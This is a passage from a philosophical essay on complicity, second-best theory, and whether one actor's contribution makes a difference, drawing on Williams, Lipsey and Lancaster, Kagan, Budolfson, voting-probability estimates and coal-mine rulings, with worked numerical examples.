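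Collins objects that intending to take part in something doesn't make us answerable for everything others do in its name. She imagines two people on opposite sides of the world who each intend to bring about a socialist revolution with whoever else intends it. If one of them hurts somebody in the attempt, the other has no duty to put it right. She makes the same point about employees of a large airline who each just intend to help operate its flights. Her objection is good in both cases, but it may not help George. Nobody at the airline was trying to crash a plane, but George's laboratory is trying to develop weapons, and he would know that when he signed the contract.

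Sharing the blame for an act doesn't always mean we must refuse to do it, because the act can still be right. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin discuss this problem in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), particularly as it affects aid organisations. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, some of those responsible controlled refugee camps across the border in Zaire and took some of the aid. An organisation that fed and treated the refugees was also helping the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed longer.

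Lepora and Goodin think complicity always counts morally against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. They judge how bad it is by how serious the main wrong is, how much the organisation contributes to it, how freely the organisation acts, what it knows or should know, and how far it shares the wrongdoers' purpose. A medical charity in the camps shares none of the killers' aims, but once it has seen where its supplies go, it can't plead ignorance. It then has to weigh the help it is giving the killers against the lives it is saving that nobody else would save.

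These questions help with George too. He would not share the laboratory's purpose, and his poverty limits his freedom, but he would be contributing directly to a serious wrong. They help less with Jim, because he would be killing a man himself rather than assisting Pedro.

### Clean hands

Anyone who refuses can be accused of putting his own clean conscience ahead of the victims' lives. If Jim walks away, he hasn't killed anyone, but twenty people die, and nineteen of them could have lived. Williams considers the charge that refusing would be self-indulgent squeamishness, and answers that it assumes what it needs to prove. If Jim's horror is just an unpleasant feeling, it obviously matters less than nineteen lives. But Jim experiences it as a sense that killing the man would be wrong, and telling him to treat it as a feeling doesn't show that he is mistaken.

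This answers the charge of squeamishness, but the villagers can instead argue that if Jim objects to killing because people's lives matter, he has the same reason to save nineteen of them. Williams largely concedes this. He asks how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed. He thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, though not obviously so, and wrong about George.

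Someone who refuses to harm one person to stop others from doing worse can defend the refusal better by appealing to that person's claims than to his own moral purity. A sheriff who won't frame an innocent man to satisfy a mob can say that the man would otherwise have been safe, and that a sheriff has no right to sacrifice him for others. Jim, who can save a group of prisoners by shooting one of them, has a much weaker defense for refusing, since that prisoner will die anyway and the prisoners themselves want him to accept.

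George's case is less clear than Williams suggests. We know only that the other chemist would work with more enthusiasm, and if that makes little difference, George can reasonably refuse. But if that enthusiasm would lead to a weapon that killed thousands of people, those people would have much the same complaint against George as the villagers would have against Jim, even though they aren't there to make it.

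An actor that is permitted to refuse to do something bad may still owe the victims help. George could turn down the job and campaign against the laboratory. A charity that leaves a refugee camp because murderers run it could use the same money and doctors to treat refugees elsewhere. Its objection to working with murderers doesn't justify spending less on refugees after it leaves.

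## Whether one actor's step towards the ideal improves matters

When the whole of an ideal arrangement is out of reach, putting as much of it in place as possible is not always the next best thing. An actor therefore can't assume that doing its own part will improve matters when others don't do theirs. In the lake example, the first four filters only make things worse. The lake has an all-or-nothing threshold, but a case from economics shows that the problem can arise without one.

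### Two regulators and a polluting monopolist

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product. If it makes Q units, it can sell them for 12 − Q each. Each unit costs the firm 2 to make and causes 4 in pollution damage, which the firm doesn't pay for. Q units are worth 12Q − Q²/2 to buyers. Subtracting 6 per unit for production and pollution leaves total welfare of 6Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 6 units.

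This market has two faults. A monopolist makes too little, to keep the price up, and a polluter who doesn't pay for the damage makes too much. A competition authority can correct the first fault by letting in enough rivals to push the price down to the cost of production. An environmental regulator can correct the second with a tax of 4 per unit, equal to the damage.

| Who acts | Units made | Price | Welfare |
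|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Competition authority only | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Environmental regulator only | 3 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Without regulation, the monopolist maximises its profit of (10 − Q)Q by making 5 units. With the tax, its profit is (6 − Q)Q and it makes 3. Each regulator makes things worse if it alone does its part of the ideal arrangement. The monopolist's high price was already holding pollution down, so introducing competition without the tax removes the only limit on pollution. The tax without competition greatly reduces the output of a firm that already produces slightly too little.

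If the competition authority won't act, the environmental regulator's best response is to pay the polluter a subsidy of 2 a unit, which would raise output to 6 and welfare to 18. If it has no power to pay subsidies, it should do nothing. Likewise, if there will be no tax, the competition authority should stop short of full competition and hold the price at 6.

Each regulator may not know what the other will do. The tax adds 8 if the competition authority acts and subtracts 4 if it doesn't, so it is worth imposing if the chance of the authority acting is above one in three. Competition adds 4.5 if there is a tax and subtracts 7.5 if there isn't, so the authority needs to be more than 62.5% confident that there will be a tax. But even if both act, the result is only 0.5 better than leaving the monopoly alone. If each regulator carries out its part with the same independent probability, that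 probability has to be above about 96% before asking both to try is better than leaving the firm alone.

### What Lipsey and Lancaster proved

The general result comes from the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). Economists already knew that, under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that this doesn't mean a real economy should get as close to perfect competition as it can. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) explains that the earlier result had tempted people to draw that conclusion.

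Their model covers any problem in which we choose the amounts of several things, x₁ to xₙ, to make some total value F as large as possible, within a limit G on which combinations are feasible. They assume that small changes in the amounts make only small changes to F and G. At the best point, every pair of goods i and n has to satisfy the condition

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

Here Fᵢ is the value of having slightly more of good i, and Gᵢ is what producing that extra amount uses up. The left side is the rate at which people could swap the two goods and be no worse off, and the right side is the rate at which the economy can turn one into the other. If the rates differed, people could gain from shifting production between the goods.

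Now suppose that something keeps F₁/Fₙ at k times G₁/Gₙ for one pair, where k isn't 1. If we maximise F again with this as an extra constraint, the right side of the condition for every other pair is multiplied by a factor that depends on how the two goods in that pair affect the constrained pair. The factor is 1 only in special cases, so in Lipsey and Lancaster's words, which Wiens quotes, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

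Suppose a monopolist charges much more for butter than it costs to make, and nobody can stop this, while margarine sells at cost. A small tax on margarine would lead some shoppers to switch to butter. The margarine they give up was worth about as much to them as it cost to make, so society loses almost nothing. The extra butter is worth more to them than it cost to make, so society gains overall. Margarine should therefore sell for somewhat more than it costs, although this would be a mistake if butter also sold at cost. There would also be no reason for the tax if the price of margarine didn't affect how much butter people bought.

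Philosophers often overstate the result. As Hammerton and Patra point out in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that we can't assume the second-best outcome will match the ideal in the respects still open to us, not that it must differ from the ideal in every respect. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof also doesn't apply to the lake, because it requires a smooth function and the lake's value jumps when the fifth filter goes in. Hammerton and Patra treat such jumps as a separate source of error. For example, if a government adds $1,000 to the pension of anyone who saves at least $1,000, someone who saves $900 comes close to the threshold but gets nothing.

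### From markets to ideals

Robert Goodin brought the problem into political philosophy in *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995), with the example of a man whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, the man may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford matches his ideal in two respects and the Mercedes in none. Goodin thinks the same can be true of liberty, equality, fraternity and prosperity, since a society might be able to have the first three together only if it is very poor. In his view, circumstances change the best way of getting as much of these values as possible, but not the values themselves.

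The car example is weaker than it looks. Hammerton and Patra reply that a man who cares about luxury has no reason to think the Ford is more like a Rolls than the Mercedes is. He has listed the wrong features. But people do make such lists for societies. Blog of the APA's *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023) describes a common argument that in a perfectly just society race would not affect who gets into a prestigious university, and that we should therefore remove it from admissions now. The ideal admissions policy might be a poor choice if it depends on other features of a just society, such as equally good schools, that are still missing. We can find out whether it does only by studying schools and universities, not by describing a just society.

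Even if a set of conditions is valuable when all of them hold, it doesn't follow that having some of them is better than having none, or that adding another to those we have is better still. In his book *Utopophobia*, David Estlund calls this mistaken inference the fallacy of approximation. Hammerton and Patra give a version of his example in which a doctor prescribes a rub and eye drops for a patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes. If the rub is out of stock, the patient should still use the drops. Another patient is prescribed pill A for his heart and pill B to control the dangerous side effects of pill A. If B is out of stock, taking A may be worse than taking nothing.

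When part of an ideal is missing, the best response is sometimes to depart from the ideal even further. Estlund's example is a limit on campaign spending, which restricts political speech that an ideal society might leave free. Where rich people can afford far more speech than others, the limit may restore some of the lost fairness. The subsidy to the polluting monopolist is another example. Crooked Timber's *On Being Radical for Non-Ideal Reasons* (2018) adds that a person with moderate ideals could have reason to pursue something more radical. If she can't have her whole ideal, getting the part she cares about most may require giving up another part that society already has.

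Goodin confined the problem to policies and institutions. Wiens argues that it can also affect the principles we should aim at. He imagines judging societies by their freedom, equality and security, where more of one means less of the others. An ideal society strikes a certain balance between each pair. Wiens argues that if something prevents the ideal balance of freedom and security, we should not necessarily still aim for the ideal balance of freedom and equality.

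His own numbers don't quite show this. He measures each criterion from 0 to 1, and the two balances in his example, f/s = 2se² and f/e = 2es², both reduce to f = 2e²s², so a society that can't have one can't have the other and has no decision to make. But a small change to his model gives an example that works. Let the value of a society be f × e × s and the limit be f + e² + s² = 1. The ideal is then 0.5 of each, with a value of 0.125. Suppose freedom is stuck at 4s², when the ideal balance would be 2s². Society could still keep freedom and equality in their ideal balance, f = 2e², for a value of 0.1154. It would do better to give up that balance too, with f = 0.6, e = 0.5 and s = 0.39, for a value of 0.1162.

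So Wiens is right, but the improvement is less than 1%. The theorem implies that keeping to the rest of the ideal is generally not the best we can do, but it doesn't establish how much we lose by doing so. The loss could be huge, as with the pills, or too small to matter.

Wiens also thinks that only some obstacles cause this kind of trouble. In his example, if circumstances only cap equality below its ideal level, we should aim for more security and the same amount of freedom, and the formula for balancing those two doesn't change. The trouble starts when something fixes the relation between two criteria, as a monopoly keeps a price out of line with cost. But his model assumes that more of each criterion is always better. Without that assumption, a cap can cause trouble too. For example, running out of pill B caps the amount of B, and this can turn pill A from a medicine into a poison.

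### Where each part helps by itself

The theorem doesn't apply when the parts are separable, which means roughly that what one part adds doesn't depend on how much there is of the others. Wiens notes that separability would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products, where the price of one thing affects demand for many others. It is easier to find outside markets. A prison that stops beating its inmates helps them whether or not other prisons stop. Someone who pays for a child's malaria treatment has helped that child even if nobody else gives anything.

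The lake would be like this if each filter restored a fifth of it. A filter would then produce 6 at a cost of 3, a surplus of 3 compared with 1 from treating water, so a factory should install one whatever its neighbours did. If all five did so, the total surplus would still be 15. The ideal is the same in both versions of the lake, so a factory can't work out from the ideal whether to filter alone.

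In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz suggests that approximation is sound if we describe outcomes by the things that are good in themselves. If these goods are separable, and more of each is always better, the best outcome we can achieve is also the closest to the ideal. He adds that this isn't true of other features. For example, if the ideal amount of something is 7 and we can't reach 6, the best amount available could be 2.

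This is plausible, but it is close to the truism that the best outcome is the one with the most good in it. The environmental regulator chooses a tax, not an amount of welfare, and the value of a tax depends on what else is in place.

Hammerton and Patra have a more practical defence. People mostly reason by approximation because they don't know how the parts of an ideal combine. Someone who knew could work out the best option directly, without asking which was most like the ideal. For everyone else, similarity to the ideal is evidence of how good an option is, and its strength varies. Weight is a fair guide to the price of gold jewellery, although craftsmanship matters too. It is a poor guide if one of the pieces belonged to a princess. Similarly, an actor with good reason to think that each part of an ideal helps by itself can reasonably take a step towards it without being certain that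 the step will improve matters.

Lack of knowledge is also a problem for anyone trying to replace the ideal with a calculated second best. Davis and Whinston complained in *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967) that economists had mostly analysed these problems as if the policy-maker knew everything. To set the right subsidy for the monopolist, the regulator must know the demand for the product, the firm's costs and the damage from pollution. If its estimates are bad enough, the subsidy could do more harm than leaving the firm alone.

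### A sequence of steps

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), John Simmons rejects the assumption made so far, that a step is good only if it improves matters straight away. He follows Rawls, whose nonideal theory is about how to move from injustice to justice, as *Justice in Theory and Practice* explains with reference to Simmons. On this view the ideal sets the direction for a series of steps, and we should judge each step by whether it helps us to reach the ideal by permissible means. A reform that makes things better today can therefore be a mistake if it blocks the way to something much better, and one that makes things worse for a while can be right.

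Amartya Sen takes the opposite view. The Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray* explains his view by comparing reformers to climbers, who don't need to know what the peak looks like as long as their next step is up. This advice works if the mountain has only one peak. If the regulators followed it one at a time, each choosing between its full remedy and nothing, they would be stuck at 17.5, with the five factories still treating water, because either remedy alone would make matters worse.

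Simmons can tell the regulators to accept a temporary loss for a later gain, but they should first work out how large the loss will be. Suppose the welfare figures are annual. If the tax comes first, society loses 4 a year until the competition authority acts, and then gains 0.5 a year, so each year of waiting takes eight years to make up. If the competition authority acts first, each year of waiting takes fifteen years to make up. The temporary loss is worth accepting only if the second regulator follows very quickly.

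A better route requires both regulators to act. The monopolist's price starts at 5 above its production cost. If the competition authority lowers the permitted mark-up from 5 to 0 in ten equal stages, while the environmental regulator raises the tax from 0 to 4 at the same pace, the price falls by 0.1 at each stage. Output rises from 5 to 6, and welfare increases at every stage. Small steps work here because the two faults shrink together. They wouldn't help at the lake, where nothing happens until the fifth filter is in place.

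Simmons's argument is easiest to accept for a society that can carry out the whole sequence. An actor that controls only one step, such as the environmental regulator, can't justify the tax by pointing out that tax and competition together would be ideal. It needs a reason to think competition will follow, either because the authority was going to act anyway or because the tax will make it more likely to act. Without such a reason, the regulator has just reduced welfare by 4.

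### Does this part depend on the missing parts?

Before taking a step towards the ideal, an actor can check whether the step's value depends on the parts of the ideal that are missing. The simplest way is to estimate what the step would add if everything else were in place, then estimate it again without the missing parts.

| Step | Gain with the other parts in place | Gain without them |
|---|---|---|
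| Tax the polluter | 8 | −4 |
| Introduce competition | 4.5 | −7.5 |
| Filter instead of treating water | 26 | −4 |
| Filter, if each filter restores a fifth of the lake | 2 | 2 |

If a step would do as much good without the others' parts as with them, the others' failure to do their part gives the actor no reason to hold back. If the step would do less good without those parts but still improve matters, the actor should check whether the same money could do more good another way. It is better to leave the step undone only if it would make matters worse without the other parts and there is not a good enough chance that the others will supply them.

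Whether a step improves matters depends partly on what we count as one step. Goodin points out that education, health and employment affect one another. Training people for jobs that don't exist may achieve little, but a government that controls both the training and the jobs can treat them as a single step. It can then check whether that step depends on anything else. An actor that controls only one of them should look for a partner who controls the other.

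The test is also easy to abuse. A regulator that doesn't want to offend the polluter can always say that a tax would be harmful in an imperfect market, and every market is imperfect. The regulator should have to name the missing part and explain how its absence makes the tax harmful. It can do so in the example because the monopolist is already making 5 units when the best amount is 6. If the firm had a few competitors and was making 9, a modest tax would improve matters even though the market was still far from ideal.

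## How much difference one actor makes

A factory owner who doesn't want to buy a filter can use the excuse that one filter makes no difference. Jonathan Glover (1975) pointed out in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that this excuse covers several arguments. One is "if I don't do it, someone else will", and another is that a single contribution is too small to matter.

These two arguments depend on different facts. A voter in a landslide can say that his vote is too small to matter, although nobody else would cast it for him. An arms dealer whose shipment could decide a war can't say that, but he might say that a rival would sell the same weapons. Glover noted that most people don't take the argument about replacement very seriously, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to answer.

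### The chance of being pivotal

A small chance of a large effect can matter as much as the certainty of a small one. Suppose a much larger lake has 101 factories and recovers if at least 61 of them filter. One factory's filter changes the result only if exactly 60 of the other 100 filter. With fewer, the lake stays dirty whatever this factory does, and with more, it recovers anyway. If recovery is worth V, then

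expected gain from one filter = V × the chance that exactly 60 others filter.

The factory should filter if this is more than 4, because the filter costs 3 and the factory gives up a surplus of 1 by not treating water.

| What the factory believes about the others | Chance that exactly 60 filter | Value of recovery above which it should filter |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 60% likely to filter | 8.1% | 49 |
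| Each is 50% likely to filter | 1.1% | 369 |
| Each is 40% likely to filter | 0.0024% | 164,000 |
| Any number of filters is equally likely | 1.0% | 404 |

The first three rows assume that the others decide independently and that the factory knows exactly how likely each is to filter. Under these assumptions, the chance of being pivotal falls sharply as the expected number of filters moves away from the threshold. In the last row, the factory has no idea what the others will do, so every number of other filters from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the chance of exactly 60 is 1 in 101. The expected gain is V/101, the value of recovery divided by the number of factories, whatever the threshold.

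How much one actor matters depends mostly on what it knows about its distance from the threshold, and can't be determined from the number of other actors alone.

### Kagan's chickens

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applies this reasoning to shopping. He assumes that a chicken on a factory farm suffers more than a shopper would lose by eating something vegetarian instead. If the butcher ordered another chicken from the farm after every sale, each purchase would do more harm than good. But real butchers don't track sales that closely. Suppose this one orders a crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales then has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of a purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The same holds if the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, even if the shopper has no idea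 what T is.

Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total number of buyers, not on the buyer's place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them, not just the 25th, could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have changed the order, because the butcher orders two crates whether he sells 66 chickens or 67. A shopper with no special information has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group whose size is a multiple of 25, so the expected effect is the same as before.

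Kagan accepts that information can change the answer. He imagines a caller proving to him that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. He would then know that his own purchase won't affect the order, and a consequentialist would have no objection to it, leaving aside its influence on other people.

### Buffers in the supply chain

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that shoppers are usually in a similar position to someone who has had that call. His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in his stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could therefore cause him to print 5,000 more shirts. But its expected effect would be one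 shirt only if there were a 1 in 5,000 chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy one this month. Given Richard's sales record, the chance is far lower.

If Richard's monthly sales follow a normal curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect of buying a shirt is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. It rises to about 0.02 shirts with a standard deviation of 1,000, and to about 0.18 with 1,500. Budolfson is clearly right about a customer who knows the sales record well, but the conclusion depends heavily on that knowledge.

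He thinks we know enough about real supply chains. Wholesalers and supermarkets routinely throw out some meat or sell it for pet food, so every stage has slack that can absorb one shopper's decision. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed and accept whatever profit results, so a one-cent price change would hardly affect herd size.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds without removing them. They usually space the thresholds further apart, so a purchase is less likely to cross one but has a larger effect if it does. He thinks the ranchers' behaviour shows only that purchases have little effect in the short run. Lower profits this year leave less money for cattle next year, and may persuade a few ranchers to switch to sheep. Hedden agrees that a shopper who knew exactly where the thresholds were could usually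 ignore them. But a shopper can know that buffers exist without knowing where the thresholds are, and he doubts that even industry experts know that. He also points out that the case against buying a chicken doesn't depend on an expected effect of one. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of about 0.01 is enough.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, start from an estimate by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. If those purchases are added one at a time, their expected effects must sum to 760,000, so they average 0.76. Your own purchase could have an expected effect near zero only if some of the others had effects well above the average. A shop assistant who knows her store's ordering policy might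 be in that position, but not everyone can be. A million purchases spread across the country in a week would add fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if three more sales there, or sales at distant shops, greatly changed the effect of yours.

In their second argument, Isaacs and colleagues let production respond to demand in jumps as large and irregular as Budolfson likes. A shopper doesn't know where total consumption lies among those jumps. If she expects Americans to eat about 9.6 billion chickens this year, with a standard deviation of 10 million, they calculate that one purchase has an expected effect on production of at least 0.68 chickens. They warn against taking the exact figure literally.

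They also deny that waste matters in the way Budolfson supposes. A grocer who always orders a thousand extra chickens and throws them away wastes far more than one who orders exactly as many as he expects to sell, but both change their orders by the same amount when sales change. The objection that signals get lost on the way to the farm also fails. If nine out of ten never arrive, the effect of one purchase falls by the same proportion as the effect of a million, and we know that a million purchases have a large effect. Norcross, whom Budolfson criticises along with Kagan, also denies that the complexity of supply chains undermines their calculations.

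The replies seem right about chickens, although Budolfson was right that nobody can establish the result without looking at the facts. Anyone who applies the argument elsewhere needs evidence that large changes in conduct have a proportionate effect, and the argument works only if they don't know where the thresholds are. Budolfson also raises a problem that better data wouldn't solve. Farmers could deliberately breed and waste so many extra animals that no single purchase affected the total. This would make the industry crueller, yet give a consequentialist less reason to object to buying its products.

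### One vote for president

Unlike shoppers, voters often know roughly how far they are from the threshold, because they can look at polls. A week before the 2008 American presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used forecasts for each state to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the presidency. A candidate needs a majority of the electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to the state's winner. They therefore multiplied the chance that the winner would need the voter's state by the chance that, if so, the vote in that state would be tied. The average result was 1 in 60 million, but in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado it was about 1 in 10 million.

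Kremp repeated the calculation in 2016. He estimated a 4% chance that New Hampshire's electoral votes would decide the election and, if they did, a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie in the state. Together these give a voter there about a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election, ten times the state's 2008 figure. According to Gelman (2016), who worked with him, voters in safe states such as Oklahoma had virtually no chance of deciding the result, and the estimates of around one in a billion were speculative.

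The value of these chances depends on the stakes. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 more than the other to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in total. With a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a vote for that candidate is worth an expected $500 to the country. At 1 in a billion, it is worth $30. These figures assume that the voter picks the better candidate. If she is only 60% sure which one is better, and a wrong choice would cost as much as a right one would gain, the $500 falls to $100.

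A single vote can trigger a recount or a lawsuit, which is Gelman's reply to the common objection that courts and recounts, not single votes, decide very close elections. One of his readers added that fraud tends to push results away from a tie, so exact ties may be rarer than the forecasts imply. Gelman thinks this might reduce a 1 in a million chance of casting the deciding vote to 0.9 in a million. This is a guess, but fraud would have to be very common near a tie to change the conclusion for swing states.

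### Effects too small to notice

Some contributions seem to have no threshold. In an example of Glover's, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred baked beans. If each bandit takes one villager's whole meal, each has obviously left somebody hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers lose just as much, but none of them would notice the effect of any one bandit. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, which the notes from Pomona College discuss, each bandit causes a fraction of the harm, even if that fraction is too small to notice.

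This works well for beans, since each bandit leaves less food, but it is harder to apply to pain. Kagan adapts a case of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current so little that the victim can't tell the difference, but with all thousand switched on he is in agony. If all that matters is how the victim feels, then none of the thousand seems to have harmed him.

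Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. If we ask the victim after each switch whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some switch, and he can tell the difference that switch makes. Hedden's version of the argument doesn't depend on what the victim can report. If each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. So at least one switch makes the pain worse, even if the victim can't tell which. Someone who has no idea which switches make it worse should expect hers to add, on average, a thousandth of the total pain.

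Hedden's version seems better, because we often fail to notice real differences. But he accepts that thresholds don't always save the argument. Suppose infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many switches are flipped. Flipping one switch can't turn a finite number of flipped switches into an infinite one, so each person can flip hers without any chance of making things worse. Consequentialists can probably accept this, since nobody has firm views about cases with infinitely many people.

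### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to look for a hidden difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, although she doesn't think it will make a difference. If challenged, the voter may say instead that voting is her duty or expresses her support. Nefsky believes that these replies change the subject, and that there was something right in the voter's original thought.

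According to Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Nefsky holds that an act can make no difference to an outcome without being superfluous. Roughly, she thinks an act can help as long as the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. At the lake with 101 factories, a filter can help while it is uncertain whether 61 factories will install one. Once 61 filters are running for good, another can't help, because a lack of filters can no longer prevent the outcome.

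In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that an individual's choice first has to matter because it can influence the outcome, and that other moral considerations can build on this. She rejects the proposal that taking part in a collective harm is what makes the choice matter.

Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if we have a reason to act when we seem to make no difference, it can't be the one she identifies. Another problem is that the account gives no way to measure how strong the reason is. Suppose a factory must choose between a filter that might help the lake and water treatment that will certainly produce a surplus of 1. If the filter has only a 1 in 41,000 chance of being pivotal, it is hard to see why the fact that it might help should count for more than the surplus. The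 factory can compare the two options by their expected value. Nefsky's account is more useful for explaining why people who pour water into a shared tank for the thirsty aren't wasting their time, even if one person's cupful makes no noticeable difference to anyone.

### How much others replace

An actor whose contribution is large can still say that somebody else would supply it. Suppose a mine closes that used to produce one unit of coal. The price rises slightly, so other mines dig more and some buyers use less. For each dollar that the price rises, let the other mines expand by s and the buyers cut back by d. The price stops rising when the two responses together fill the gap of one unit, so it goes up by 1/(s + d). Then

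coal that other mines replace = s/(s + d)

fall in total output = d/(s + d).

If the other mines expand three times as readily as buyers cut back, they replace three quarters of the lost coal. They replace all of it only if they can expand without raising the price, or if buyers will take the same amount at any price. If they are already working at full capacity, they replace none of it until someone builds more capacity. "Someone else will do it" is therefore usually a claim about what share of the reduction others will undo, which economists call leakage.

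When a buyer abstains instead, the price falls. Producers cut output by s/(s + d) of the amount forgone, and other buyers take up the rest. Norwood and Lusk's figure of 0.76 for chicken means that if people buy a hundred fewer chickens, farms raise about 76 fewer and other people eat about 24 more. In the simple market described here, that would make s about three times d. A farmer who gave up raising chickens would then reduce total production by only about 24 for every hundred he stopped raising, because his rivals would raise the other 76. So in this market, not eating a chicken would reduce production about three times as much as not raising one.

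That comparison depends on a simple model, which leaves out, for example, the years that rivals might need to build new barns, when production would be lower. The market for chicken feed also responds, as Isaacs and colleagues point out. But the comparison shows why a producer can't use the figure for consumers, or a consumer the figure for producers.

### Coal mines in court

Judges have had to decide whether a new coal mine is excused if other mines would supply the same coal. In 2015 the Land Court of Queensland recommended approving Adani's proposed Carmichael mine. It accepted that power stations would burn as much coal without the mine, because they would get it elsewhere.

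A US federal appeals court took the opposite view in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The bureau had approved four coal leases in Wyoming on the assumption that, if it refused, other mines would supply the same amount of coal and emissions would hardly change. In the terms used above, it assumed that d was zero. The judges held that this assumption was irrational because it ignored supply and demand. If less coal came from Wyoming, the price of coal would rise and other fuels could compete better.

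In 2019 Brian Preston, the chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine. The company had argued that other mines would produce the coal instead, but he found no certainty that they would. He added that a development's unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might do the same damage.

Preston's first point is about evidence, and anyone who cares only about results could accept it. His second is harder to justify by results alone when the alternative is close to certain, because refusing the mine would then do little for the climate. It fits better with the view that people are responsible for the harm they do even if someone else was ready to do it.

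### Jobs

The philosopher William MacAskill applied the argument to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). Someone who takes a job at a charity usually displaces another applicant who would have done the work nearly as well, so she makes less difference than she seems to. If she instead takes a well-paid job at a bank that does some harm, the applicant she displaces would have done much the same harm, but probably wouldn't have given half his salary to effective charities. If she does give that much, nearly all of her donations are extra, while most of the harm would have happened without her. MacAskill concludes that the bank can be the better choice for someone who wants to do good.

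The argument is strongest when an employer has one vacancy and several equally good candidates. It is weaker when skilled people are scarce, since a charity that can't get its first choice may leave the post empty. Every extra applicant also makes hiring a little easier or cheaper, so an employer may end up with more staff, just as a market with one more mine ends up with more coal. We also have to count what the rejected applicant does instead. If he would have been a mediocre banker but becomes a good teacher, his teaching is part of the difference the donor made by taking his place.

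How replaceable someone is also depends on whether others are willing to step in. Suppose five chemists are qualified to make a poison, and each would take the job if offered it. One chemist's refusal would not stop the poison from being made, but if all five refused, nobody would make it.

### Better and worse replacements

Even if others fully replace the work an actor gives up, they may do it differently. A new mine could produce as much coal as the old one but poison a river that the old one left clean. People who say "someone worse will do it" are making a claim about how the work will be done as well as how much of it will be done.

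Suppose an actor would do 10 units of harm in a job. If it refuses, somebody else takes the job with probability r and does h units of harm. Refusing prevents an expected 10 − rh units. If the replacement would do 12 units of harm and is 80% likely to appear, refusing prevents an expected 0.4 units, even though the replacement would do more harm. At 90%, refusing adds an expected 0.8 units. Refusing and accepting lead to equal expected harm at about 83%. If the replacement would do only 5 units of harm, refusing is better even when somebody else is certain to take the job.

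George the chemist, for example, would need to compare what he and the more enthusiastic candidate would each achieve at the weapons laboratory. If George is the better chemist, he might advance the research further than the other candidate, even without any enthusiasm for it.

When people refuse a job on moral grounds, there is some reason to expect bad replacements, because those left to take it are likely to have fewer scruples. But actors also have a motive to think badly of their rivals. A firm that says its replacement would be worse should be able to name the likely replacement and show, from both firms' records in similar work, that the rival causes more harm.

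## How others respond to what one actor does

When one factory installs a filter, its neighbours may change their plans, and this can change whether the factory should install one. Suppose the factory expects each of the other four to filter with a probability of 0.55 and otherwise to treat water. If it can't change that probability, the chance that all four will filter is about 9%, and treating water is better than filtering by about 1.3. Now suppose the neighbours can see the new filter from the shore, and seeing it raises the probability to 0.70. The chance that all four will filter rises to 24%, and filtering is better by 0.8, even after subtracting what the neighbours spend on extra filters and the surplus they lose by treating less water. If they would have done nothing instead of treating water, filtering is better by 1.4.

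The influence has to be fairly strong. If the neighbours would otherwise treat water, raising the probability from 0.55 to 0.60 only reduces the loss from 1.3 to 0.9. The probability has to reach about 0.67 before filtering is worthwhile.

Influence can also work in the other direction. Suppose an actor cuts its pollution by one unit, and each of n others responds by cutting m units more than it would have. Pollution then falls by

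1 + nm.

Suppose one actor cuts its pollution by 1 unit, and let m be the resulting change in the amount each other actor cuts. With four others and m = 0.5, total pollution falls by 3 units. If each of the four instead cuts 0.1 units less than it otherwise would have, m is −0.1 and pollution falls by only 0.6 units. If m is below −0.25, the first actor's cut increases total pollution.

### Why others may do less

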